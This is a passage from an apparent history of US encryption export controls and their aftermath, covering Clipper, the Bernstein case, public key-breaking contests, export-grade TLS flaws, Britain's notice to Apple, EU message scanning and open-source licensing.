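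Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. They gave no reason and stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. The outcome left other programmers unsure what they could safely publish. People abroad could go on copying PGP whether or not its author went to prison.

The Clinton administration's main attempt to steer encryption was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. Clipper offered buyers stronger encryption than DES, with an 80-bit key and an algorithm designed by the NSA. In return, two federal agencies would each hold half of a secret number unique to the chip, an arrangement called key escrow. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to read the chip's messages. Use was voluntary, and the government allowed exports of Clipper devices because it could still read their traffic.

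Few people outside the government wanted a device to which the government held a key, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also get around the government's access. Clipper used a checksum of only 16 bits to verify the data that identified each chip to investigators. A user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use Clipper's encryption without leaving investigators a way in.

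In 1995 the administration proposed easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that the keys' owners deposited copies with an approved holder. Later proposals replaced the term "escrow" with "key recovery" and let companies hold their own spare keys. In 1998 a US government advisory committee complained that foreign officials and security companies were using the policy against American sellers, often by telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. Clipper failed mainly because the government tried to steer buyers towards a product that most of them thought was worse, but left them free to buy something else.

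The courts considered whether the government could require people to get a licence before publishing a program. In 1994, officials had ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that exporting a diskette with the same programs required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

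In *Bernstein v. United States*, Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so a licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. The government answered that it was regulating what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas it expressed. People have since made the same argument in disputes over AI model weights. A federal judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to let a larger panel rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein never won a final ruling from the appeals court. An Ohio judge had sided with the government in 1998 in a similar suit by Peter Junger, a law professor, and an appeals court revived that case only in April 2000.

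### Breaking the keys in public

During the legal disputes, volunteers showed how little protection the keys permitted for export gave. They first attacked messages encrypted by Netscape's exportable browser. From January 1997, RSA Data Security, an American encryption company that wanted longer keys, offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists most of the results.

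| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers run by about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days | About half |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
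| February 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 computers at once | 13 days | 58% |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | 96 days | 52% |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% |

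None of the 40-bit attacks needed a government's resources. An undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the 1996 search on a single computer. Goldberg's search ended three and a half hours after the contest opened. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) explained that he had used idle machines at Berkeley and that students and staff at many large institutions had access to as much computing power.

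The large volunteer efforts against DES were less worrying than a single machine that could break it, because nobody could secretly assemble tens of thousands of computers to read a stolen message. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, unveiled such a machine. EFF had built it in under a year for less than $250,000, to answer officials who said that breaking DES would take months and networks costing millions. An ordinary PC controlled more than 37,000 small search units, each testing about 2.5 million keys a second. EFF said at the time that it could publish the complete design only on paper, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules.

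The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. Trying every DES key at that rate would take a little over nine days, so finding the right one in 56 hours was lucky. Trying all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys would take about 12 seconds. The chips were built for DES and could not have attacked RC4, the algorithm in most exported software, but the comparison shows roughly how much weaker 40-bit keys were. By 1998, an exported 40-bit product might keep out a casual snoop but not a business rival with a modest budget, and a large company or a criminal group could afford to break DES.

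### The rule changes of 1996 to 2000

The government relaxed the controls in steps. In late 1996 it moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for building key recovery, which would let investigators read messages, into later ones. This permission was to last two years. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The administration was using access to foreign markets to reward companies for adding key recovery.

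The bargain quickly lost its appeal because the contests of 1997 and 1998 showed that 56-bit keys were no longer secure enough. At the end of 1998 the government stopped asking for key-recovery plans. That December the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls. Bills on encryption exports reached the committee stage in both houses of Congress in 1999 but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That September the White House announced that it would relax the controls much further on its own.

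The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers in nearly every country. Most products still needed a technical review first, but a company could ship if it heard nothing within 30 days of submitting a complete request. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. The embargoes on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

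Programmers got simpler terms if their source code was public and nobody had to pay a fee to use it in commercial products. They needed no review and had only to email the Bureau the code's internet address, or send a copy, by the time they published it. People who downloaded the code did not have to notify anyone. The Bureau confirmed that posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, which removed a risk that no volunteer could have managed. It said these terms partly took account of the "open source" approach to software development.

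### What the controls achieved

Strong encryption was developed abroad despite the controls. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be similar in quality on average. An industry group campaigning against the controls helped pay for the survey. The count does not show how many people used the products, and some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

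Foreign companies benefited from the rules. The survey quotes an advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software and had opened an American office. By then encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of other software too.

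Supporters of the controls cared more about whether most foreigners would use strong encryption than whether a foreigner could find it. The National Research Council summarized their case in 1996, starting with the dominance of American software. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. Foreign companies sold many specialized security products, but a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor or an operating system, with encryption built in. Many people who would use encryption that came with their software would never install a separate program. Supporters added that much of the foreign traffic intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

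The Council agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. It also pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so a general lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules had weakened American products as well. But Inman gave a similar explanation when he told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users took up the new ideas much more slowly than the NSA had feared, because outside governments "there was no demand". He was describing a period that began well before the commercial internet, when the controls had little demand to suppress.

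The controls probably delayed strong encryption for foreign users of mass-market software by about four years. Americans could buy a browser with 128-bit keys by early 1996, while most foreign customers had to wait for the January 2000 rule unless they qualified for an exemption or installed extra software. The amount of intelligence gained from this delay is secret. Even someone with access to the intercepted messages would have to guess which senders would have used strong encryption if it had come with their software.

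The intelligence gain from the controls was probably uneven. Major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The Council thought that hostile states were also among the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software. Messages were more likely to stay readable if they came from people who took no special care, including ordinary businesses, officials of poorer governments and some criminals. An intelligence agency can learn a great deal from such people. The claim that the controls kept traffic readable for years longer is therefore plausible for the late 1990s, but no public evidence shows how much of that traffic mattered. Bomgardner remarked that the NSA continued to carry out its mission after Diffie and Hellman published, but that would be true whether the controls had worked or had been unnecessary.

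The harm the controls did is easier to see. The Council described a break-in at an American multinational's office in China, apparently by Chinese nationals who copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard for the company to install because a Chinese company owned the site. Even in the United States, customers of Netscape and Microsoft got weaker protection, and weak encryption modes left over from the export rules caused security flaws long after 2000.

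### Why the controls ended

Commercial pressure probably did the most to end the export controls. The government had exempted banks early, when they were the main customers for encryption, and later made exceptions for health care and online merchants. As shops, manufacturers and their customers began sending payments and confidential data over the internet, there was less reason to limit strong encryption to a few industries. The rule of January 2000 merged these exceptions into one general permission. American sellers also had far more to lose from the controls than in the 1970s, when the NSA's opponents were mainly academics.

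Foreign supply made the commercial argument more urgent, because each refused licence could now mean a sale for a foreign competitor such as Brokat. In its January 2000 rule, the Bureau promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members. Foreign products had been available for years while the controls continued, but they mattered more once they threatened American companies in a large and growing market.

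Publishing encryption code also undermined the controls only in part. PGP was available abroad for more than eight years before the rules changed, and in 1997 its developers legally exported a new version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. These copies made it impossible to deny strong encryption to anyone determined to use it, but they did not add it to the software most people already had, so the controls could still serve part of their purpose.

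The courts' influence is harder to judge. The White House announced its new policy four months after Bernstein won before the appeals panel, and the exemption for public source code removed much of his complaint. His lawsuit may well have shaped that exemption. But the panel's decision concerned source code, and the government could have kept restricting finished products such as browsers even if the ruling had stood. Without the lawsuit, companies would probably have won the right to sell strong encryption abroad at about the same time, but volunteers might have waited longer for the right to publish its source code with only an email notifying the government.

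## Encryption after the controls, 2000 to 2026

From January 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere, but most web browsing stayed unencrypted for another fifteen years. In 2015, Firefox users still loaded more than 60% of pages over connections that anyone on the same network could read or alter. Export controls had been only one obstacle. Website owners still had to pay for encryption and set it up, and few visitors noticed whether they had.

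### The Advanced Encryption Standard

By the late 1990s the US government needed a replacement for DES, whose 56-bit keys volunteers had broken in public. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, opened a competition to anyone in the world. Entries had to be royalty-free and work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Fifteen qualified, and cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break one another's designs. NIST cut the list to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information.

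As with DES, the government steered the market by choosing a standard, but with AES it steered buyers towards stronger encryption, and outsiders could check its reasons. AES spread worldwide, and from 2010 Intel added AES instructions to its processors, which made encryption faster. But the web had not stayed unencrypted for lack of good algorithms, since browsers could already use 128-bit keys before AES existed.

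### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that described mass surveillance of internet traffic. Google responded by speeding up its plans to encrypt the links between its data centres. That October, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ had been copying data from such links at Google and Yahoo. Yahoo made encrypted connections the default for its email in January 2014. Google had done this for Gmail in 2010, so the disclosures sped up a change that had already begun.

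The disclosures also damaged trust in NIST. In 2006 it had approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Two Microsoft researchers had warned in 2007 that the designer could have built in a secret way to predict them, and Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had. RSA Security had made the generator the default in a widely used toolkit, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST told people to stop using the generator in September 2013 and later removed it from its standards.

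### Free certificates and browser warnings

Large companies could afford to encrypt their sites, but smaller ones had less reason to. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection. The certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site, and browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust. According to Mozilla's Internet Health Report, these authorities charged up to hundreds of dollars a year, and certificates were difficult to install.

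Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose founders included EFF and Mozilla, issued its first certificate in 2015. Its certificates are free, and software does most of the work. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a test, such as placing a particular file on the site. Passing the test shows that the applicant controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The program later renews it automatically. In 2020, according to figures quoted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* (2020), Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and about $3.35 million a year, which works out at less than two cents per site.

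Browser makers, meanwhile, discouraged unencrypted websites. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or other sensitive information, according to the security news site Threatpost. In July 2018, Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to all unencrypted pages. Browsers also began reserving some features for encrypted sites.

Firefox data show how quickly HTTPS spread. The first four figures come from TechCrunch (2018), Linux Today's *Let’s Encrypt* and Slashdot's *Firefox Users Reach HTTPS Encryption Milestone*, and the last comes from Let's Encrypt.

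| Date | Share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Launch of Let's Encrypt, 2015 | 38% |
| August 2016 | 45.5% |
| October 2016 | Just over 50%, for one day |
| September 2018 | 75% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

These are shares of pages loaded, so a busy site counts for far more than a quiet one. They also cover only one browser, which had about 8% of web users in mid-2016. But the rise is too large for these limitations to explain.

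The effects of free certificates and the warnings are hard to separate, because the two arrived within about two years of each other and each made the other more effective. A warning is more useful when the site's owner can fix the problem for free. Let's Encrypt told TechCrunch that it "catalyzed" the change but wasn't solely responsible, which seems fair. Some of the growth would probably have happened without Let's Encrypt, since Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, had begun offering its customers free certificates in 2014.

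### Encrypted messaging by default

HTTPS protects a message on its way to a company's servers, where the company can still read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this by keeping the keys only on the devices of the people talking. PGP had offered it for email since 1991, but users had to manage their own keys, and few did.

In April 2016 WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users. It used a method developed by the small team behind Signal, a free messaging app. Users only had to keep the app up to date. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began making end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023. These decisions by one company gave strong encryption to far more people than PGP had in a quarter of a century.

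### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

As encryption spread, researchers discovered that the old export controls had left weaknesses in it. When a browser connects to a server, they first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the list of methods had to include weak "export-grade" ones for foreign customers, such as those using public keys of only 512 bits. A new version of TLS, the main web encryption protocol, still included them in 1999 (Adrian, 2016, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*). Many servers still accepted these weak methods more than a decade after the rules had changed.

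In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server would then reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could work out the private key with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change the traffic between browser and server. Servers often reused the same weak key, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

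Logjam, announced that May, applied the same trick to the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. This time the flaw was in TLS itself, so it affected every modern browser. Most vulnerable servers also used the same 512-bit prime number, which corresponds to 11 in the Alice and Bob example. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the full paper on Logjam, an attacker who spent a week on calculations for that prime could then break individual connections in about a minute.

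DROWN, announced in March 2016, exploited servers that still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995, even if the victim's browser did not. An attacker recorded modern encrypted connections, then sent altered pieces of them to the server through SSLv2. The server's replies used export-grade encryption with only 40 secret bits, so the attacker could try every possibility and gradually recover the key to one of the recorded connections. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (*DROWN*, 2016) did this in under eight hours for $440.

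The research teams scanned the internet to count the servers that were vulnerable when they announced each flaw. The figures for FREAK come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), those for Logjam from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), and most of those for DROWN from Aviram and colleagues. The share of popular sites exposed to DROWN comes from Nadia Heninger's talk *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

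| Flaw | Million most popular sites | Servers with certificates browsers trust | All HTTPS servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | Not given |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The NSA's website was among those exposed to FREAK. According to *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015), most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates seemed to belong to networks such as Akamai, which deliver pages for many other sites. After those networks began removing the export modes, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were at risk fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Over the same period, the share among the million most popular sites fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%, probably because many separate operators had to act.

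These flaws had other causes besides the export rules. FREAK also required faulty browsers, and DROWN required operators who had kept a long-obsolete protocol running. The DROWN team had no reason to believe that anyone had used its attack before the announcement. But a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption in the 1990s had left both Americans and foreigners exposed in 2016. Nobody could have measured that harm when the rule ended.

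### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control exports of tools for secretly breaking into computers and phones, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technical knowledge for developing it. Security researchers objected that the controls could also cover a report of a newly found flaw sent to the foreign company that needed to fix it, and so might slow the repair of the weaknesses that spyware exploits.

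The US Commerce Department proposed strict rules in 2015 but shelved them after protests from researchers and software companies. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted reporting flaws and responding to cyberattacks, and narrower American rules took effect in March 2022. The controls let governments refuse spyware sales but did not require them to. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

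### Britain's demand to Apple

Governments that want access to encrypted data now usually press the companies that provide the encryption. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can issue a secret order, called a technical capability notice, requiring a company to keep the technical ability to help investigators. Journalists reported in early 2025 that Apple had received one over Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even under a court order. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

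In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand to Apple that would have exposed Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued another order in September. The new order applied only to British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to a judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

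On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. Apple, the government and the campaign groups bringing a separate claim expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. People outside Britain could still switch on the feature in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

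The government has already got part of what it wanted. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to British users' iCloud backups and can hand over their contents when the law requires it. How much this helps investigators depends on how many suspects would have turned on the feature, and nobody has published that number. British users who aren't suspects have also lost the option of using it to protect their data from hackers who get into Apple's systems.

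### The European proposal to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to search private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse material. A service can't search encrypted messages on its servers, so it would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, argues that the technology for recognizing known abuse images works and preserves privacy. A group of security researchers wrote in 2021 that client-side scanning would amount to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

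The obligation to scan has since lost support. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position without it, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary law that lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts that negotiators had also provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. The main remaining dispute was over unencrypted messages. Parliament wanted searches limited to particular suspects and approved by a judge, while the Council wanted companies to remain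 free to scan everyone.

A draft leaked on 1 December 2026 reopened the question of encryption. In it, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The campaigner and former member of the European Parliament Breyer (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*) reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU reached agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). As of 5 December there is no deal, and the next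 round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted services stay in force until April 2028.

### Rules, defaults and large firms

Rules made strong encryption legal to sell and gave the world a trusted algorithm, but they had little direct effect on how many people used it. One of the few rules that required web encryption, a White House order of June 2015, applied only to federal websites. Most people got encryption because someone else changed a default, and only a small number of organizations could do that. Meta could encrypt a billion people's messages with an update. A few browser makers could show a warning to nearly everyone on the web. They also decide which certificate authorities to trust, so Let's Encrypt could not have succeeded without them. Let's Encrypt has since become a chokepoint itself, with certificates on 60.5%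 of all websites in 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt*.

These organizations mostly wanted more encryption for their own commercial and political reasons, so governments did not have to force them. But the same concentration means that governments need to pressure only a few companies. Britain had to order only one company, Apple, to change what millions of iPhone owners could do. A careful criminal can still encrypt files before uploading them to iCloud, but most people will use whatever Apple provides.

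## Open-source licences and the limits of their control, 1983 to 2026

Apple could withdraw a feature from British iCloud users because it alone runs iCloud. Nobody has that power over a program that anyone may copy, but the people who wrote it can still attach conditions to the copying. Programmers have done this with copyright licences since the 1980s, and have used them to force companies to publish code they had kept private. They have had much less success controlling what people use software for, which some AI developers now hope to do with licences.

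### Copyleft and permissive licences

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a project called GNU to write an operating system that everyone could share and change. If he had given up his rights in the code, a company could have modified it and sold the result without the source. He used copyright to prevent this. A program's author automatically has the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it, so everyone else needs permission. Stallman gave everyone that permission in advance, on the condition that anyone who distributed the program or a modified version also provided the source under the same terms. This condition is now known as copyleft, and anyone who breaks it has no permission and infringes copyright.

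Stallman published the GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989. Version 2 followed in 1991 and covers the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. A company that adds features to a GPL program and sells the result inside a device must put the whole modified program under the GPL and either supply the source code or offer it in writing. Each customer receives a licence directly from the original authors. A customer who changes the program and passes it on has the same obligations to the next recipients. Distributors can't add restrictions. A distributor that breaks the terms loses its licence, but its customers keep theirs.

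The GPL's duties begin only when somebody distributes a copy. A company can modify a GPL program and publish nothing, even if it lets the public use the program over the internet, because no copy leaves its servers. The Affero GPL, a stricter licence, also requires anyone who modifies a program to offer the source code to people who use it over a network.

Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache require little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text. A company can therefore put such code in a closed product and keep its changes secret.

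### The Linksys router

The Linksys WRT54G, a home wireless router, ran on Linux, but the company had not released the source code. Miklas (2003) emailed Linksys, heard nothing for a week, and on 5 May asked the Linux developers' mailing list about it in *Linksys WRT54G Wireless Router*. An employee then confirmed that the router used Linux and promised to raise the matter with management. A month later the code had still not been released, so Miklas posted a detailed complaint, *Linksys WRT54G and the GPL*. Erik Andersen (2003), who maintained BusyBox, a set of small GPL utilities also used in the router, replied within hours that extracting Linux from the router's software had taken only a few minutes.

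Linksys told Miklas within days that the omission was unintentional. By September it had opened a "GPL Code Center" on its website, but Miklas reported that the router's kernel contained functions that were missing from the published code. Landley (2003), another developer, thought Linksys probably didn't know this, since it was unlikely to have built the site to post code it knew was incomplete. This is plausible, because Linksys had bought much of the router's software from suppliers.

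In January 2004 volunteers used the released code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for routers. It let owners add features and keep fixing their routers after the manufacturer stopped supporting them. OpenWrt now supports more than a thousand models from many companies. The release did not include the source code for the chip maker's wireless driver, so early versions of OpenWrt had to use the driver unmodified.

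Linksys would probably not have published the code without the GPL, since it released nothing until people complained. But the GPL could not make Linksys keep using Linux in later products. In 2005 the company moved the WRT54G to a proprietary operating system that needed less memory, and sold the Linux version as a separate model for enthusiasts.

### What courts have enforced

Linksys gave in without a lawsuit. The first important court test of the GPL came in 2004, when Harald Welte, who helped write Linux's firewall software, sued Sitecom in Munich for selling a router that contained his code without the source or the licence text. The court ordered Sitecom to stop distributing the code until it complied with the licence. It held that the GPL was valid under German law and that Sitecom had lost its right to the code by breaking the terms.

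In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court ruled that breaking an open-source licence could infringe copyright, not only breach a contract. The difference matters because people who give a program away have few lost sales to claim for, whereas a copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying. Robert Jacobsen led a project that wrote free software for model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names or the licence terms. A trial judge had treated this as a contract matter, but the appeals court held that the terms were conditions on the permission to copy. Katzer later agreed to pay $100,000. The project used the Artistic License, but the reasoning also applies to the GPL.

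The first American suit to enforce the GPL itself was filed in September 2007, according to FOSS Force (2025). Most such cases end before a judge has to interpret the licence. In 2009 Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, sued 14 electronics companies over BusyBox. Linux Today reported that by the time a court ruled against Westinghouse, which had failed to comply with its duties in the case, the other 13 had settled or were in productive talks. Complying is usually cheaper than fighting, because a company mainly has to publish code it already has.

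Copyright holders brought all the earlier American cases over version 2 of the GPL, according to DLA Piper (2026), and few programmers have the time or money to sue. In *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, the Conservancy is suing as a customer. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, asked for the source code and received what it considered inadequate answers. According to PPC Land, Vizio made six failed attempts to supply the code. The Conservancy sued in 2021, seeking the code but no money.

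The Conservancy argues that the GPL gives every buyer a right to the source code, and that Vizio also promised the code directly, through a menu on the television. In December 2025 the judge tentatively sided with the Conservancy on Vizio's duty to provide the code, but in February 2026 she sent the case to trial. She found that the law on buyers' rights was unsettled and that the two sides disputed who had asked for the code and when (Baker Botts, *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, 2026). A jury was due to hear the case from 10 August 2026, though the Conservancy's case page, last updated in February, gives the date only as late 2026. No outlet appears to have reported a verdict by early December.

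Vizio won on a narrower point in December 2025, when the judge ruled that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software or to keep the device working afterwards. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, celebrated the ruling. The Conservancy maintains that buyers are still owed the scripts used to install the software. Version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, does require companies to provide installation information, but Linux stayed with version 2. A television's owner may therefore win the right to read and change its code but have no way to run the changed version on the television.

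### The shift to permissive licences

While courts were upholding copyleft, programmers increasingly chose other licences. WhiteSource, a company that checks software for licence problems, put copyleft's share of the open-source components it tracked at 59% in 2012 and 33% in 2019. Copyleft is rarer still in AI. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 6.3% of licences in a sample of Python applications that use AI models were copyleft and 90.6% were permissive. Among the models with a stated licence on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, 0.6% used copyleft. These samples are too different to form a single trend, but they all suggest that copyleft is now a minority choice.

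Copyleft's share of open-source code has fallen partly because companies pay for much open-source work and prefer code they can combine freely with their own. When the GNU project moved its compiler to version 3 of the GPL, Apple stopped taking new versions and funded a permissively licensed rival. Copyleft code is still important, since Linux runs most web servers and every Android phone.

Companies also share a lot of code that no licence obliges them to share. A company that keeps its changes private has to refit them to each new public version, so contributing them is often less work. Copyleft probably makes the most difference when a company would rather keep its changes secret and has no good substitute for the program.

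### Forks and the DeCSS order

Every open-source licence allows forking, which means copying a project to continue it separately. This limits the power of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. If maintainers make decisions that enough contributors dislike, the contributors can leave and develop their own copy.

In March 2024, the database company Redis dropped its permissive licence for new versions because cloud companies were selling its software as a service without paying. Within days, former contributors had started a fork called Valkey from the last permissive version, with support from Amazon and Google. Redis began offering an open-source licence again in May 2025. A fork gets the code but not the project's name or staff, so a maintainer keeps a good deal of power if nobody is willing to replace them.

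Courts are no better able than maintainers to recall published code. Film studios encrypted DVDs with 40-bit keys, and in 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked them. In 2000 a federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS or linking to it. An appeals court upheld the order, accepting that code is speech but holding that the law may regulate what the code does. The magazine complied, but other people kept copies online, printed the code on T-shirts and encoded it as a prime number. Free media players can still unlock DVDs.

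The studios did keep the technique out of most commercial products. Companies that sold DVD players kept buying licences from the industry, and in 2009 a court stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs. As with PGP under the export controls, the law deterred businesses with something to lose but did not stop determined users from getting the code.

### Restrictions on use

Some programmers have wanted to control what people do with their code as well as how they share it. A licence that does this can't qualify as open source under the Open Source Definition, published in 1998 by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source. The definition forbids licences to discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor", so a licence can't bar military contractors or abortion clinics, for example. The rule has a practical purpose,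 because a product can contain code from hundreds of projects. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could easily tell how they were allowed to use the product.

In September 2019, the programmer Seth Vargo learned that the software company Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He deleted tools he had written that Chef's customers relied on, but Chef was entitled to copy them and soon restored them. Further public protests then led Chef to announce that it would not renew the contract.

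That month another programmer, Coraline Ada Ehmke, released the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative said it was not an open-source licence, and few large projects adopted it. It would also be hard to enforce. Andersen could find his code in a Linksys router because Linksys had sold copies to the public, whereas an agency can misuse a program on its own computers, where the program's author cannot look. A copyright claim is also unlikely to deter a government that is prepared to violate human rights.

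The law also gives software authors less help in controlling use than in controlling copying. Copyright covers copying and distribution, which copyleft regulates, but someone who lawfully owns a copy of a program generally needs no further permission to run it. Version 2 of the GPL leaves running the program unrestricted. An author who wants to control use has to make permission to copy depend on how the program is used afterwards, or persuade a court that the user agreed to a contract.

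### Licences for AI models

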